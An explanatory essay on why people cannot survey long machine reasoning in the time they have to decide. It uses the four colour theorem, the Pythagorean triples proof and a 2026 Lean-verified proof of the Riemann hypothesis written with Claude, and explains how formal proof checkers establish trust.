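# Surveyability of AI reasoning: why people cannot follow machine computation in the time they have to decide

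## What it means to survey a piece of reasoning

A piece of reasoning is surveyable if a person can go through its steps and judge whether they hold. The term comes from the philosophy of mathematics. David Hilbert and Ludwig Wittgenstein used German forms of it for written proofs, according to *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023), and in 1979 Thomas Tymoczko applied it to proofs by computer. Surveyability is now an issue well beyond mathematics, because computers produce forecasts, share trades and written advice by processes that their users, and often their builders, do not follow step by step.

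A short proof shows the easy case. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²) and that their product, 65, is one as well (7² + 4²). The same holds for any two such numbers. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Multiplying out gives

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

and, after adding and subtracting 2abcd, the terms regroup as

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

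The whole proof takes fewer than ten lines, and anyone who remembers school algebra can check it in a few minutes. A million-line proof could also use only school algebra, with no line harder than those above. But a reader who spends ten seconds on each line would need nearly 2,800 hours to check it, which is more than a year of full working days, and an error in any line may invalidate the result. Real proofs can be this long. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) points out that satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a large logical formula can ever be true, sometimes produce proofs that fill terabytes.

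### Checking, understanding and stepping in

People may go through a piece of reasoning to check that its result is right, to understand why it is right, or to step in before the result takes effect.

The proof about sums of squares shows that checking an argument is different from understanding it. Avigad uses it as an example of an argument that is plainly correct but leaves the result mysterious, because the reader does not see why the terms should regroup as they do. He compares it with a proof that uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. The Gaussian proof lets a reader see why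 the result holds, which they could not learn by re-checking the algebra in the first proof.

Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré as saying that most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof follow in this order rather than another, not just that each step is valid. Avigad himself proposes that understanding consists of abilities. On his account, someone who understands a proof can justify each inference in it and could also have found the proof, or others like it.

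Bassler, in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguishes local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, a proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Wittgenstein seems to have meant something narrower by surveyability. *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006) interprets him as meaning that a person can reproduce a proof with certainty, in the way one copies a picture, which takes no mathematical insight.

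The value of checking a proof without understanding it is disputed. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can be valuable as a source of knowledge without being strictly correct (translatable into a formal system), and that strict correctness does not guarantee this value. If they are right, a program that certifies every line of a proof still does not give mathematicians everything they want from it.

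Stepping in differs from both because it has a deadline. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but not necessarily in less time than the machine takes to run, so their criticism might come long after it was of any use. The deadline need not be short. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

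A person can stop a machine by cutting the power, without having checked or understood anything. For Wiener, the difficulty was knowing when to do so. He compared it to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

More recent philosophical definitions include a time limit. Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its relevant elements at that time. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, narrows this to an inability to follow the steps from input to output "in a timely manner to the decision-maker". Opacity in this sense depends on who is responsible and how long they have. An investigator with six months may be able to survey a process that was opaque to the operator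 who had to decide that night. Schliesser holds that neither users nor engineers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, can survey the steps in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

### Symbols and grain

How much a reader can learn from a single step depends on what the step is made of. Computation is symbolic when each of its units stands for something a person can name, such as a rule, a formula or a line of proof, and sub-symbolic otherwise. The usual example of sub-symbolic computation is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and each input then produces more numbers inside the network, called activations. Avigad describes the rules of such a network as spread across its weights and impossible to state explicitly, whereas older symbolic programs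 ran on rules that people had written by hand.

Granularity is how finely a description divides a process into steps, and the same process can be described accurately at many levels of detail. For example, multiplying 347 by 286 can be described as a single step that gives 99,242. On paper, it takes nine single-digit products and about a dozen small additions. Inside a processor, it is a long series of switching events in a circuit with thousands of transistors.

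The steps of a computation can be very small without being meaningless, as the multiplication shows. An engineer with the circuit diagram can say which binary digit each wire carries, so even the switching events are symbolic, though they are tiny and very numerous. A toy neural network with twenty weights may need no more arithmetic than the sum on paper, yet a weight of 0.37 in it need not stand for anything.

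When Alan Turing analysed computation in 1936, he began from operations so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. Nobody can reasonably doubt a step that small, but dividing a calculation this finely also gives it the greatest number of steps. Readers of mathematics tend to work with steps of intermediate size. In *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, Lamberov (2024) adds a third kind of surveyability to Bassler's two. In this "mesoscopic" kind, a person grasps elementary steps in groups.

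### Three explanations and what they predict

People may be unable to follow much machine reasoning for three reasons. The steps may have no meaning for a reader (representation), they may be too small and too numerous (granularity), or there may be too little time to follow them before someone has to act (speed). More than one of these explanations may hold in a given case, but each implies a different remedy.

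| Explanation | If the process runs more slowly | If it has fewer steps | If someone rewrites it in readable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | No help: the reader has longer to look at numbers that mean nothing | No help | Helps |
| Granularity | Little help, unless the reader can spare months or years | Helps | No help if the length stays the same |
| Speed | Helps | Helps if the shorter version fits the time available | No help if the readable version still arrives too late |

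Tally marks are a pure case of the granularity problem. Every reader knows what a stroke means, but hardly anyone can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven at a glance. *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* notes in its discussion of Turing that people can take in only up to about four objects without counting. Writing the numbers as 10 and 11 removes the difficulty by reducing the number of marks. This complicates testing the explanations against each other, because a rewrite that makes reasoning more readable usually changes its length too, and a fair test of representation has to hold the length fixed.

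### Inspection time and the decision window

Granularity and speed meet in one simple relation. Inspection time is the time a person needs to examine a piece of reasoning, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The decision window is the time between the moment a result is available and the moment someone must act on it or can no longer prevent its effects. A person can inspect the reasoning only if

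number of steps × time per step < decision window.

Suppose a program recommends an action, gives its reasons in 1,000 steps, and leaves its operator one hour to approve or refuse. At ten seconds a step, reading them all takes 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes. After an hour, the operator has read 360 steps and must decide without seeing the other 640. To allow time for every step, someone could shorten the argument to 360 steps, make each step readable in 3.6 seconds, or delay the action for three hours. Three readers who split the steps between them would finish in about 56 minutes, but the team might check every step without anyone understanding the whole argument, because each reader would have seen only a third of it.

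The inequality is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because a reader who doesn't understand the steps can't follow them however much time they have. Unlike someone who must decide by a set time, a reader of mathematics seldom has a deadline, so only their patience or lifespan limits how long they can spend on a theorem.

People can't check a written step of reasoning faster than they can read it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a person can read about forty words once in ten seconds.

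That is the rate for ordinary reading, and judging an argument is slower. Some older tests in Brysbaert's review are closer to inspection because they asked readers to spot something wrong. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students read college-level paragraphs and ticked a word in each that did not belong. They averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put the rate at 200 words a minute for learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test and 138 for memorising it. His figures are rough guides, since he also put normal reading at 300, well above Brysbaert's average. Even so, these figures suggest that the operator would need more than ten seconds a step. If each of the 1,000 steps is forty words long, a reader at 130 words a minute needs just over five hours.

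Short-term memory also limits what a reader can survey. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold roughly seven chunks in short-term memory. A chunk is a group of items remembered as one, such as the letters of a familiar word. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) presents a wide range of evidence for a smaller limit of three to five chunks. A reader can easily keep two earlier lines in mind while checking a step that rests on them, but will probably have to look back through the pages if the step rests on eight, which makes it slower to check.

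Mathematicians deal with this by breaking long proofs into lemmas, small results that a reader can take up one at a time. Avigad compares working this way to assembling a complex machine in parts, with a few components on the table and the rest on shelves or in a warehouse until they are needed. Once a reader has accepted a lemma, they can set its proof aside and remember only its statement. Somebody still has to read the proof of each lemma, though, and those hours count towards the inspection time.

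## The four colour theorem and other proofs too long to read

A proof broken into lemmas is still too long to read if there are millions of them. Proofs of that length usually work by exhaustion, which means listing every case that could arise and checking each one. The method is routine when the list is short. For example, no square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, because the square of an even number leaves 0 and the square of an odd number leaves 1. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used the method to prove the four colour theorem, with a list so long that only a computer could check it.

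According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and mathematicians tried to settle it for the next 124 years.

### An unavoidable list of reducible configurations

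The proof assumes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. Every map with fewer countries than this minimal map needs at most four colours.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed that every map in which at most three countries meet at any point, and none encloses another, has a country with five or fewer neighbours. He then tried to show that no such country can belong to the minimal map, the smallest one that needs five colours. If a country has three neighbours, one can merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free, and the minimal map did not need five. With four neighbours, Kempe first had to free a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. He used swaps for five neighbours as well, but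 Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that one swap can spoil another in that case.

Mathematicians call a group of countries reducible if it cannot occur in the minimal map, and they call a list of groups unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. Kempe's list was unavoidable, but he had not shown that its last item, a country with five neighbours, was reducible. Appel and Haken replaced it with a much longer unavoidable list of larger groups, called configurations, and showed that all of them are reducible. This proves the theorem because the minimal map would have to contain at least one of these configurations, yet none of them can occur in it.

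To show that a list is unavoidable, they used a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced. The method gives each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so a country with five neighbours has a charge of +1, one with six has 0 and one with seven has −1. In any map of Kempe's kind, the charges add up to exactly 12. Moving charge between neighbouring countries by a fixed rule doesn't change this total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. They then had to work out what can surround such a country.

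Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours, as must be true of the minimal map. Each country with five neighbours gives 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours.

- A country with five neighbours gives away its whole charge unless at least one of them has only five or six neighbours.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
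- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1. It becomes positive only if at least six of the seven are countries with five neighbours, and then two of those lie side by side.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5. Larger countries fall further short.

Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to another that has five or six. Anyone can check this argument in a few minutes, but it doesn't prove the theorem, because neither kind of pair is reducible. Appel and Haken changed their own, more complicated rule about 500 times before it led only to reducible configurations, and they analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand along the way.

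The computer tested whether configurations were reducible. Each configuration is surrounded by a ring of countries, and the program tests whether each possible colouring of the ring extends to the countries inside, if necessary after colour swaps like Kempe's. Adding one country to the ring roughly triples the number of colourings and quadruples the computing time. An early program by Heesch's student Karl Dürre took 26 hours to test one difficult configuration with a ring of 14 countries.

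Accounts of the proof differ on the number of configurations. Appel and Haken report 1,482 in the final proof and 1,200 hours on three computers. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834, the length of the list before Appel and Haken shortened it. The journal's referees checked the discharging from the full notes, a task Appel and Haken thought a person could do in a couple of months, and used an independent program to check the reducibility of the configurations.

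### Shorter lists and a machine-checked proof

People also doubted the part of the proof that they could read. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's story of an early talk on the proof at Berkeley, where listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. In the early 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40 per cent of the discharging argument and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

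*The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) reports that its authors began to read the original proof but soon gave up. Checking it would have required them to write a good deal of software and type in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the hand-written part. It took them a year to make their own proof by the same general approach, using 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, where the original had more than 300 rules. A person can check their discharging argument in a few months, and a computer can check it in a few minutes. Checking that the 633 configurations are reducible still requires a computer.

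A longer list of configurations can also simplify such a proof. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used 2,822 configurations, more than four times as many as Robertson and colleagues. All of them pass the most mechanical test for reducibility, so his proof needs only that one kind of test.

Both proofs depend on programs written specifically for them, which may contain mistakes. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that running such a program several times on the same input is weak evidence that it is correct, because a programming error gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2005 he completed a version of the 633-configuration proof in Coq, a general-purpose proof checker. He first proved that his program for testing reducibility is correct, then ran it in Coq on each configuration.

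That program has to go through about 20 million cases for each configuration with a ring of 14. Of the 633 configurations, 137 have a ring of that size, so these alone produce about 2.7 billion cases. A person who dealt with one every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 3,800 years.

The Coq proof is about 60,000 lines long. According to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, a reader needs to study only about 200 of those lines, which define real numbers, maps and colourings, to be sure that it proves the right theorem. The reader must still trust Coq, the compiler and the processor, but their other uses test them far more than a single proof could.

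None of this explains why four colours are enough. *On the Four Color Problem* calls the original solution inadequate for that reason, even if all of its claims are correct, since a decent proof should at least explain its result. The mathematician Edward Swart, quoted by Secco and Pereira, answered that if this proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof by exhaustion. That seems too strong. The two-case proof about squares explains its result, because a reader can hold both cases in mind and see that there is no third.

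### Tymoczko's argument

Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked what they had accepted. His argument runs as follows, in the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira:

1. A mathematical proof convinces people, people can survey it, and someone could write it out in a formal system.
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because no one could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
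3. Mathematicians fill this gap by trusting the computer. That trust rests on facts about the physical world, such as whether the machine works properly, so running the program is a kind of experiment.
4. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore knows it a posteriori (through experience), and has changed what they mean by "proof".

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians would have to give up or revise four common beliefs: that people know all theorems a priori (by reasoning alone), that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs, not experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

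The second step depends on what surveying a proof means. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in the whole proof at a glance and sometimes means verifying it line by line. Hardly any serious proof can be taken in at a glance. Using Bassler's terms, they find that the four colour proof lacks local surveyability, the step-by-step kind, but has a good deal of global surveyability. A reader who has followed the outline above can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem without checking any of the configurations.

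The third step also has a gap. Suppose a thousand clerks had done the reducibility calculations on paper over several decades. No one person could have surveyed their work either, so everyone would have had to trust that the clerks were careful and honest. If trust of this kind turns a calculation into an experiment, it does so because the calculation is long, and the computer only made such a long calculation practical.

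### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, people need surveyability to find out whether they have a correct proof, but it is not part of what makes something a proof. He compared the computer to a good mathematician whose complicated proof he could not follow. His failure to follow it would not make it a proof in a new sense of the word, and the same is true if a machine produces the proof using the same methods and nobody can follow it. The worry that such a proof contains a hidden error is the familiar worry that any proof may be wrong.

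This answers the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but leaves open what entitles people to believe a theorem whose proof they cannot check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker took up that question, also in 1980. They accepted that relying on a computer brings in empirical assumptions but denied that this was new, because human calculation has empirical aspects too. Someone adding a long column of figures, for instance, relies on their eyesight, their memory and the figures on the page staying the same. If Tymoczko's reasoning were sound, much of the mathematics done before computers would also count as partly empirical.

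In 2008, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only a posteriori, but he did not think this made the theorem doubtful. Secco and Pereira quote him as saying that a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a similar report from a person.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that knowledge of a theorem proved by computer can be a priori. He separated what a person needs in order to receive a result from what justifies believing it. People need working eyes to read a proof in a book, but their justification for the theorem includes no premise about eyesight. Burge held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless they have a reason for doubt, and he extended this to computers. Neither Burge nor Prawitz claims that anyone has surveyed the proof, but they disagree about whether the machine's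 reliability is part of the evidence for the theorem or only something a person needs in order to receive the result.

Long before 1976, mathematicians trusted results they had not checked. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that mathematics today depends on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why software should not get the same trust. One difference is that somebody has usually read each of those pages, while nobody has read the 2.7 billion cases.

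Wittgenstein's view is stricter than any of these. In notes from 1939 and 1940, published after his death in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he made surveyability part of what a proof is. On his account, a pattern of signs too long for a person to reproduce with certainty proves nothing, and someone who rewrites it in a notation that people can take in has produced a proof where there was none before. Teller would say that the proof was there all along and the new notation made it easier to check. Wittgenstein's position has the awkward result that whether the same logical steps prove a theorem depends on how they are written down. But it also suggests a remedy for an unreadable proof, which is to find a shorter way of writing it.

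### Two hundred terabytes

Some proofs remain far too long to read even after heavy compression. One example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number from 1 upwards can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

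Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the positive whole numbers cannot be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The first claim is easy to check, because a computer can test a given colouring in a second. The second claim covers every possible colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of such colourings has 2,356 digits.

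No computer could try all the colourings one by one. Discarding numbers that could make no difference left 3,745, and a program then split the problem into a million cases. Each case is a list of 12 to 49 assumptions, such as that one number is red and another blue. The program split every case again, making billions of smaller ones, and a satisfiability solver showed that they all lead to a contradiction. The proof also had to show that the million cases cover every possibility. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or about two days on 800 processor cores running together.

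The individual steps are simple. If 3 and 4 are both red, then 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form another triple. The solver follows forced choices like these until some triple comes out all one colour, and then records that its assumptions cannot all hold. Some steps do not follow logically from the problem but still simplify it safely. For example, the two colours are interchangeable, so the proof can fix the colour of the number 2,520 at the start without affecting whether a valid colouring exists.

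Part of the result has a short explanation. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every successful colouring up to 7,824. These include 5,180 and 5,865, which share one colour, and 625 and 7,800, which share the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone with a calculator can check these sums, but the claim that the four numbers must have those colours depends on another computer search.

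The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues compressed it to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate that lists the cases. Anyone with about 13,000 hours of processor time can use it to regenerate the proof. Checking the proof takes about another 16,000 hours.

Two hundred terabytes is 200 trillion characters of plain text, or about 33 trillion words at six characters a word, including the space. Reading that at Brysbaert's average speed of 238 words a minute would take 2.3 billion hours, or nearly 1.2 million years of full-time work. At the slower rate of 130 words a minute, it would take more than two million years. An average case, one of the million, would take a person over a working year to read, while the computer checked it in about a minute.

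Nobody can follow the proof because it has too many steps. The other two possible explanations, representation and speed, don't apply. The steps are all symbolic, each is a definite statement about the colours of particular numbers, and a child could check many of them. Nobody has to act on the theorem by a certain date. Symbolic form is therefore not enough to make reasoning surveyable, which bears on proposals to make machines more transparent by having them reason in rules or in logic. Heule and colleagues themselves describe proofs of this kind as, to a human, "a giant heap of random information".

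It is not clear whether every proof of the theorem must be this long or only this one. A clever idea may one day replace the million cases with a few pages, as people have hoped for the four colour theorem since 1976. But logicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems with short statements have no proof short enough to write down. Heule and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists for any number of colours, not just two. They think it conceivable that the conjecture is true but can be proved for each number of colours only by a huge case search like theirs. The searches might then grow so fast with the number of colours that the whole conjecture could not be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

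## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's language model. The four colour and Pythagorean triples proofs are long because a computer had to go through a huge number of cases, but this proof is long even though it relies on ideas from number theory. Other people confirmed it by computer within a day, before anyone had read it.

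The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to every complex number a + bi except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part a = 1/2.

The position of the zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes up to any x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π). This limit is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion, and it would also hold for values of x too large for anyone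 to check by counting.

### Six weeks of work and a day of checking

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, which gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. By his account, he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields decades ago, but their argument uses a feature that is hard to find in the whole numbers. Each theta lift substitutes for that feature. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Alpöge acknowledged the proof uses techniques outside his field that he does not fully understand.

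Alpöge published the proof as 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. All of it was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. He said posting a huge, unreadable text would have been inappropriate, and added in a footnote that he had tried it anyway and passed 250,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the page count as fact. On 23 November Alpöge said the page count was a joke and apologised for it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

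The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof on 21 November. Two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November.

### How a small program checks a long proof

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Wegner's example is a three-line proof that A implies A. The first line assumes A, the second repeats it, and the third concludes that A implies A. The checker records the assumption, then confirms that the second line copies a recorded statement and that the third has the form its rule requires. It goes through the proof once, without searching, and doesn't use the meaning of A.

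Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. Lean checks a proof by working out what kind of object it is and comparing that with the theorem. Once Lean has checked a theorem, later proofs can use it without Lean rechecking its steps, much as a human reader uses a lemma.

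Authors rarely write these objects out in full. A line of Lean code may just be a command to simplify an expression, and a program called a tactic then builds the detailed steps. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks them. If a tactic or a language model produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it, so a person needs to trust only the kernel and the machine that runs it, not whatever produced the proof. This is why de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it with other programs. A programmer can study a small kernel, even though nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, and the same kernel checks every other Lean proof.

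Kernels and the software around them can still have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described one that made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Running the same version again would have given the same answer, a problem Gonthier warned about with special-purpose programs for the four colour theorem. Checkers written by different people in different languages are a better safeguard because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

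### The four criteria

The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which IT之家 (2026) reprinted in full, applies four criteria from a blog post of 12 November. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody chose the criteria to suit his proof. They are:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
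4. The proof is valid.

Computers did most of the work for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical exports, which are files that list the detailed proof but contain nothing that can run. Compiling a Lean library can run programs inside it, and a malicious program might interfere with the check, so the checkers read only the export.

For the third criterion, the communities wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked what the proof assumes, since anyone can "prove" the hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. He found only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). These axioms let one treat logically equivalent statements as equal, choose an element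 from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same. The five main theorems he checked also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used, for example, to study how many primes end in 7.

Several checkers accepted the export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. These formal proofs address the risk of a flaw in the logic that all the checkers share, which using several independent programs cannot remove. The joint statement also lists Lean's official kernel among the successful checkers, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still running on 22 November, after the other checkers had finished. The two accounts may refer to different people's runs.

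The first criterion needed human judgement. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is roughly that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can compare this with Riemann's conjecture in a minute or two. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. The clause excluding s = 1 stops that value from affecting the hypothesis.

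The reader must also check the definition of ζ, because the code could be a valid proof of the wrong statement. If someone had mistakenly defined ζ as a function that always equals 1, it would have no zeros, the "hypothesis" would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a one-line proof. Understanding AI therefore goes too far in claiming that the proof could be wrong only if all of the verification programs had unnoticed bugs.

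There is good evidence that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) develops the theory of zeta and L-functions in Mathlib and uses it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that work. The paper appeared before Alpöge's release, so experts could examine the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before any proof depended on it.

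In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another prize problem, on the mathematics of particle physics. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly rules out as a solution unless further properties are proved. A proof checker cannot settle this objection, because someone has to read the description and compare it with the theorem.

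### Minutes to check and months to read

In Sutherland's tests, the independent checker con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, accepted it in about 27 minutes 42 seconds, according to HeadTopics. A third program, lean4lean, checked all 175,187 files. Five files initially reached the program's limit on computing steps but passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

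The faster time works out to about 89,000 lines of the original code per second. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. That is far less than the million years or more needed to read the Pythagorean triples proof, and a small team could finish within a few years. But ten seconds a line is optimistic, because a line that calls a tactic may stand for a long piece of reasoning, and the reader also has to know the Mathlib definitions it uses.

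*Understanding AI* expects mathematicians to spend the next few months studying the proof to learn how it works. They can't read all 17 million lines, so they will need shorter versions and explanations.

The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof hours after Alpöge's release. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians can read Masullo's argument but had not finished checking it. Alpöge's proof is the safer evidence at present that the hypothesis is true, because computers have checked every step, although nobody understands all of it. If Masullo's proof is correct, readers may learn more from it about why the hypothesis is true.

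### How much of the length was waste

Most of the original proof's length was unnecessary. The 300,000-line version is less than 2 per cent as long as the original, and the 76,000-line version is less than half of 1 per cent as long. The second is only about a quarter longer than Gonthier's Coq proof of the four colour theorem.

| Version | Lines | One reader at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
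| Original, 20 November | 17,374,215 | 24 years |
| First shorter version, 25 November | about 300,000 | 5 months |
| Second shorter version, 25 November | about 76,000 | 5 weeks |

Line count is a crude measure, because a shorter version may pack more into each line, leave more work to tactics, or prove fewer of the five theorems. But even at a minute per line, a reader could get through the shortest version in about eight months, so this proof, unlike the Pythagorean triples proof, is now short enough for a determined person to read.

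Length is not the only obstacle to understanding the proof. A specialist who read the 76,000 lines would see which theorems depend on which, but a Lean file gives a routine calculation and the central idea in the same form, and Lean does not require the author to mark the difference. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao uses the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof. Someone who has spent months on a problem knows which approaches failed and which steps matter. Some of this knowledge gets into the paper they write, but shortening a proof does not add it.

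Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he repeated the computer checks, found no errors, and released a draft account of the methods for other mathematicians. The draft is 265 pages long and incomplete. Specialists can discuss such a text, look for its main ideas and compare them with what they already know. But the computer checks covered only the Lean code, so a reader who relies on Rubinstein's account has to ask whether it describes the same argument.

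An OpenAI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from the same autumn, took up 49 pages. This hypothesis is a weaker version of Riemann's and requires only that all the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page. Such a short summary presumably has fewer, larger steps, with the routine ones left for experts to fill in, so only people who already know the field can follow it.

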